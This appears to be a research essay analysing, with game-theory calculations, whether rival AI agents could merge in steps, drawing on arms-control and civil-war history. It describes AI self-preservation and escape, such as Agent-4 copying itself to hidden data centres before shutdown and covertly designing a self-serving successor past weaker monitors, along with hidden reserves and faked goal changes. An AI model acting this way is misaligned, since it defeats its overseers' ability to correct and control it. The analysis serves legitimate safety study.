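The superpowers built a good deal of trust, but they kept large nuclear arsenals. START I, signed in 1991, was their first agreement to reduce long-range nuclear weapons rather than just limit them (Brookings, 2016). It still allowed each side 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. A state that hid a few dozen more would have gained almost nothing, because the other side could still have destroyed it. When the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it, neither country was left defenceless.

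The United States and the Soviet Union came closest to discussing a final step at Reykjavik in October 1986, when Reagan and Gorbachev talked about abolishing nuclear weapons. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine Reagan's missile defence programme to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Missile defence would have mattered more as the arsenals shrank, because a shield that can stop ten missiles is of little use against thousands but could be decisive against a rival with only ten. Hidden warheads also become more valuable as the total approaches zero.

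The Cold War is good evidence that rivals can build trust through concessions, but it is little evidence of whether they would complete a merger. Civil wars are a closer comparison, because two armies usually can't both remain in one country after a settlement. Rebels have to disband or join a single national army, and the government has to share control of it. Each side must give up the forces that would protect it if the other broke the agreement.

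Barbara Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, compared how wars ended between 1940 and 1990. Negotiation settled 55% of wars between states but only 20% of the 41 civil wars she studied, or about eight. Most of the other civil wars ended with one side defeated or expelled. Walter argued that the main obstacle was surviving the period in which the parties had to disarm, rather than agreeing on terms, since many of them did negotiate. Negotiations usually failed unless an outside power promised to enforce the agreement, in which case they succeeded whatever the parties' aims, ideology or ethnicity.

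Rival states that disarmed one battalion at a time would still have a last battalion to disband. The decisive step might come well before that, once one army was too small to resist a surprise attack.

Outside help doesn't always have to be overwhelming. When the war in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) ended, roughly 20,000 guerrillas gathered at assembly points, where about 1,300 troops from Britain and other Commonwealth countries monitored the ceasefire. Those troops could not have won the war for either side, but attacking them would have meant a confrontation with Britain and its partners. That kind of penalty from outside the bargain could secure the last step of a merger.

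Walter's figures may overstate how much guarantees achieve, because outside powers can choose which agreements to back and may prefer those that already look likely to last. With only about eight successful settlements, it is hard to separate the effect of a guarantee from the effect of that choice. The figures also don't show that disarming without a guarantor is impossible, since some parties who failed to agree may have disliked the terms or expected to win. But even if guarantees explain only part of the difference, the figures suggest that rivals who can negotiate a compromise often fail to carry it out when doing so would leave them defenceless.

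## What changes when the parties are AI agents?

AI agents differ from armies and governments in ways that could make a merger easier or harder. Nobody appears to have published a formal model of AI agents merging in steps, but there are informal sketches of the idea. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that two superintelligences could supervise the building of a third that both trusted, then hand it "small tranches of power" until it could carry out their deal itself. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, an American and a Chinese AI design a common successor that replaces them both. Neither source works out what an agent would gain by defecting at each step, so the calculations below apply general game theory to AI agents.

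### Fast transfers and slow factories

Two AI agents could make and check thousands of small transfers in the time two governments need for one. Shorter periods have the same effect as more patience, as in the merger with no last step.

But the checks have to keep up with the transfers. Suppose A and B each send one unit a minute, but take ten minutes to confirm that a unit has arrived. If B stops sending, it will receive another ten units before A notices. B gains 10 and A loses 6, just as if they had divided the merger into ten steps instead of a hundred.

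Some resources also can't move as fast as an AI thinks. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, three AIs agree to divide the universe and build a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the division. Consensus-1 needs special chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. For the first few months, the parties shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and hope that less than 5% remains hidden. The deal could collapse at any time during this period.

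A year between steps may be a very long wait for a fast agent. In *AI 2027*, copies of one AI think about 50 times as fast as people, so a calendar year gives them about 50 years of thinking. If such an agent discounted the future by 10% for each year of its own thinking, its discount factor over a calendar year would be about 0.005. A merger with no last step needs a discount factor above 0.6 from one step to the next, so the steps would have to be less than about five weeks apart.

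An agent that cares only about the final number of paperclips has no reason to discount in this way. But if fifty years' worth of research happens between two steps, one agent could still overtake the other. Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that a party whose power is rising cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms.

### How often to check

Checking a partner takes time and effort. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as checking less often. Trust in this sense differs from the probability an agent assigns to its partner being benign, although an agent that is more confident in its partner will usually check less.

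Perret and colleagues model a population of agents that play repeated games and copy strategies that do well. One strategy checks its partner every round until it has seen enough cooperation, typically three rounds' worth. After that it cooperates without checking three times out of four, but returns to checking every round if it catches its partner defecting. Another strategy exploits this by cooperating until its partner checks less often, then always defecting. They compare this second strategy to an AI that behaves well until its developers stop watching closely.

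The trusting strategy did well even with these exploiters around. In the prisoner's dilemma, it was the most successful strategy when each check reduced the payoff by a moderate amount. When the researchers cut its later checks from 25% of rounds to 4%, cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma and rose in the stag hunt, where defecting is less tempting.

The agents in this model never know which round will be the last. In a merger they do, which makes it more dangerous to check less often. Suppose A checks a random quarter of the steps in the ten-step merger. If B starts defecting with ten steps left, it can expect to defect for nearly four steps before A catches it, gaining about 38, compared with 40 from finishing honestly. With nine steps left, B would gain 37 from defecting and 36 from finishing honestly, so it does better to defect from the second step on. If A checked every step,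 B wouldn't do better by defecting until the last two.

A would have to check more often as the merger went on, which is the opposite of the trusting strategy. To deter B by checking at a constant rate for the rest of the merger, A would need to check about 23% of the remaining steps if ten were left, 48% if five were left and 83% if three were left.

Smaller steps make occasional checks safer. In a hundred-step merger where A checks a quarter of the steps, the other agent gains by defecting only in the last nine, which contain 9 units. But A needs about 25 checks instead of ten. If each check uses up 0.1 of a unit, an agent that checked every step of a 400-step merger would lose its whole gain of 40 units to checking.

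### Proving that nothing is left

Dai's case for easy coordination depends on both agents being able to inspect the successor. Even if an agent's goals were hidden in a neural network, Dai thought the agent might be able to isolate the parts that encode them, and the two agents could then train a successor on a weighted average of their goals. Agents that could do this could merge, and would outcompete agents that couldn't.

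One reply is that coordination may be harder for AIs than for people. A program that breaks an agreement can evade punishment by copying itself to computers anywhere in the world, while a person has a body and can't hide as easily. AIs may also vary more than people in their goals and ways of thinking, which would make it harder for them to predict each other.

Both arguments could be right, since they concern different parts of the merger. The successor can be one machine in one place that both sides can inspect. But to prove that it has handed everything over, an agent would have to show that it has no copies or computers left anywhere. A can count the 10 units that B has just delivered much more easily than it can be sure that B has only 90 left.

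In the AI Futures Project's scenario, an AI called Agent-4 secretly sends copies of itself to crypto-mining farms and small data centres before a Chinese company finishes shutting it down. It had earlier treated such an escape as a last resort, because it would then have little computing power and no powerful allies. A copy is dangerous mainly if it has hardware to run on, and large data centres are hard to hide, so two agents might do better to count chips and power stations than to search for copies.

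A small hidden reserve still matters more as the merger nears its end, just as hidden warheads matter more as arsenals shrink. Suppose B secretly keeps 5 units on top of its declared 100. B leads A by 105 to 100 at the start and by 15 to 10 with one step left. After the last step, B has 5 units and A has none.

It may be unclear who belongs to each party. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, points out that copies of one model can have very different goals if they start with different instructions. A deal with A would have to bind all its copies. *AI 2027* imagines 400,000 copies of a single AI. If each had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of refusing to merge, the chance that at least one refused would be 98%. A single refusing copy would hardly matter unless it controlled something important, such as a data centre.

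### A successor that polices its makers

*AI 2027* offers an answer to both hidden reserves and open defection. As the successor replaces the old AIs, it takes over more of each side's infrastructure and can use it to enforce the deal. If one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, that side has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the successor, as well as everything the other side has. Once the successor runs most of a side's infrastructure, it can also find that side's hidden data centres.

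In the metal example, an agent that defected 10% of the way through would have 90 units against 110. At 30% it would have 70 against 130, and at 90%, 10 against 190. The successor therefore becomes a stronger deterrent as the merger goes on, while the deterrent from future gains gets weaker.

The unraveling could stop if the successor stores the metal it receives and, after eight steps, is strong enough to make both agents finish. By then it holds 160 units and each agent holds 20. Steps nine and ten are no longer voluntary, so both agents can count on gaining 8 from them. At step eight, even a hostile agent therefore expects 4 + 8 = 12 from an honest exchange and 10 from defecting. If the agents take turns, backward induction leads them to complete the merger. If they move simultaneously, completing it is an equilibrium, but mutual suspicion could still prevent it.

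Yudkowsky and Soares's sketch also needs voluntary transfers only until the third AI can carry out the deal, but the agents must trust this successor before they have finished merging. *AI 2027* presents the arrangement as removing the need for trust or goodwill between the two sides, but that requires both to be confident that the successor has the goals they agreed on. The AIs in the AI Futures Project's later scenario are fairly but not entirely certain that they have built their deal into Consensus-1. If a faulty successor would take an agent's metal and give it nothing, the agent should agree only if it is more than 60% sure that the design is sound, the same threshold as for trusting a rival with a single transfer.

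A large gap in ability would make this harder. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's developers expect it to design a new AI that follows their rules, but it secretly designs one to serve itself. The weaker AIs monitoring it can read most of its research but understand only some of it. If A were much more capable than B, it could similarly hide a flaw in their successor. B would have reason to refuse, or to insist on a design simple enough for it to understand.

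The successor's power also depends on who controls its weapons. If it stores metal but has no means of using force, a defector can ignore it. If it has those means from the first step, both agents are vulnerable to any fault in it almost immediately. They could arm it gradually, but they would need to finish before so little was left to merge that honesty was no longer worthwhile.

### Capabilities that do not divide

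Much of what an AI controls can be divided very finely. The agents could replace computer chips a few at a time, and they could grant permissions in even smaller steps. *How to Count AIs* predicts that AI agents unsure of a partner's intentions will protect themselves at first, then share more permissions as they grow more confident that the partner's goals match their own. For example, B could let the successor read the files on one server before letting it run programs there.

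Knowledge is harder to hand over safely in small steps. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 teaches a weaker Chinese AI how to improve itself, and within weeks the Chinese AI is nearly as capable. The Chinese developers then freeze their copies of Agent-4, partly because they no longer need them. The Chinese AI remains loyal to Agent-4, but a hostile partner could have ended the alliance at that point, when Agent-4 couldn't take back what it had taught and had much less left to withhold.

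A secret weakness in a rival's defences is a still harder case. If A has found a weakness in B's defences, it loses its advantage as soon as it tells B. If A says nothing, the secret becomes more dangerous as B hands over resources it could use to recover from an attack. B can count A's metal at every step and still not know that A has a decisive capability, so neither smaller transfers nor faster checks would help.

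### When the parties disappear

After a complete merger, neither original agent can enforce the agreement. If A shuts down as agreed but B keeps something back, A can't punish B, and only the successor can act against B. The agents might agree to shut down at the same moment, but each would do better to keep running while the other shut down.

An agent that wants only paperclips loses nothing by shutting down if its successor will make as many paperclips as agreed. Other agents may care about their own survival. The copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* don't mind being shut down individually, but the group wants to continue and grow. Suppose an agent values its continued existence as much as 5 units of metal. In an honest final step, it would gain the equivalent of 4 units and lose 5, so it would refuse even if it were otherwise benign. It would agree only if the successor preserved it in some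 form or gave it more for the last step.

### Changing goals instead of handing over resources

Two agents could also merge by making their goals more alike, as Alexander's superintelligences do in *values handshakes*. Suppose A starts to care about B's payoff, giving it weight w and its own payoff weight 1 − w. When A hands over a unit, it loses 0.6 and B gains 1. A does this willingly if

w × 1 ≥ (1 − w) × 0.6, which means w ≥ 0.375

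Above this weight, A prefers to hand over its metal whatever B does, even on the last step. If B's goals have changed in the same way, neither is tempted to defect.

The temptation to cheat returns when the agents change their goals. If A changes its goals and B only pretends to, A will willingly hand over all 100 units while B keeps its own. This is the original prisoner's dilemma, except that A now has to verify what B wants rather than what B has delivered.

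A small change in goals can also have a large effect. If A raises w in steps of 0.05, it hands over nothing at 0.35 and everything at 0.4, so that one step is decisive even though it looks no different from the others.

The change is smoother if some units are harder to give up than others. Suppose each unit still brings the receiver 1, but the cost to the giver ranges evenly from 0.2 for the cheapest unit to 1 for the most expensive. The average is still 0.6. An agent now gives up its cheapest units first:

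| Weight on the other's payoff | Highest cost it will accept per unit | Units it hands over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 17 |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 38 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 58 |
| 0.45 | 0.82 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 |

Small steps work better here than with ordinary transfers, because each change makes an agent give up only units it was already almost willing to give. If the agents raise the weight from 0.17 to 0.5 in 11 equal steps, each would gain less than half a unit by refusing any one step, judged by its goals at that moment. In the original metal example, it took 120 equal transfers to get the gain from refusing that low.

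But this also makes gradual change dangerous. If B is only pretending to reciprocate, A's losses will seem small to A at every step, because A is judging them by goals that have already moved towards B's. By A's original goals, the whole process would be a disaster. If A could foresee this, it would refuse to begin unless it could check B's goals. It would also want to be able to undo its own changes if B turned out to be cheating, but by then it might no longer want to undo them.

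The weight needed can also rise over time. In Mohseni's model, an AI's payoff is likewise a weighted average, in this case of its own goal and human welfare. If the AI always wants more resources, then as it becomes more capable, the weight it must put on human welfare to keep humans as well off as they were before AI existed approaches 1. Similarly, if A becomes ten times as good at making paperclips, it loses 6 instead of 0.6 by giving up a unit of metal, and it will do so only if w is at least 0.86. If the agents had settled on equal weights beforehand, A would stop handing over metal, although its goals hadn't changed. As Mohseni stresses, the numbers depend on how one measures each agent's payoff, so the agents would also have to agree on units.

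A narrower change might be enough. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions that an agent may want to alter its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. The agent could keep its other goals and would hand over its last units because it had promised to. Its partner would still need to verify that the change was real and lasting.

### How well would AI agents coordinate?

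Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that advanced AIs would keep promises to humans. They don't expect training to produce anything like human honour, and once an AI became superintelligent, it would have nothing to fear from breaking its word. A young AI might sincerely promise to share the universe, but humans couldn't tell whether the superintelligence it grew into would keep that promise.

They are more optimistic about deals between superintelligences, because each could read the other's mind. They compare an AI to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. Their institute also helped develop FairBot, a simple program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*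 (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) explains that programs that read each other's code can cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma. Agents that can verifiably bind themselves would therefore escape the whole problem.

Two rivals might not have this ability when they start to merge. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, agrees that AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people, but he expects the ability to grow gradually and vary among AIs. He thinks humans will probably hand over control when AIs are only modestly better than people at coordinating. Dai has replied that gradual progress could still end with AIs acting as a single agent, and that the limits of current systems are weak evidence about future ones.

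If Barnett is right, there may be a long period in which AIs can monitor each other's transfers but can't prove what they will do later. Merging in steps would be most useful during that period. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that finding practical ways for agents to establish trust and transparency is an important open problem, so we shouldn't assume that AIs will be able to read each other's intentions reliably before they need to.

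Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a weaker AI can't necessarily make promises that bind the smarter version it turns into, which is also a problem for slow mergers. If A and B keep improving themselves during a year-long merger, the agents that take the last step may not think like the ones that took the first. Each would have to check its partner again after every major improvement, or both would have to stop improving until the merger was complete.

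Even two agents with identical goals might not trust each other with resources. Each might doubt that the other shares its goals, or think that the other is wrong about the facts and will waste what it receives. Suppose A and B both give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. A unit of metal that A keeps is worth 0.3 to it, as before, while a unit it gives to B is worth 0.5 if B uses it well and nothing otherwise. A will keep its metal if it thinks B is more than 40% likely to waste it.
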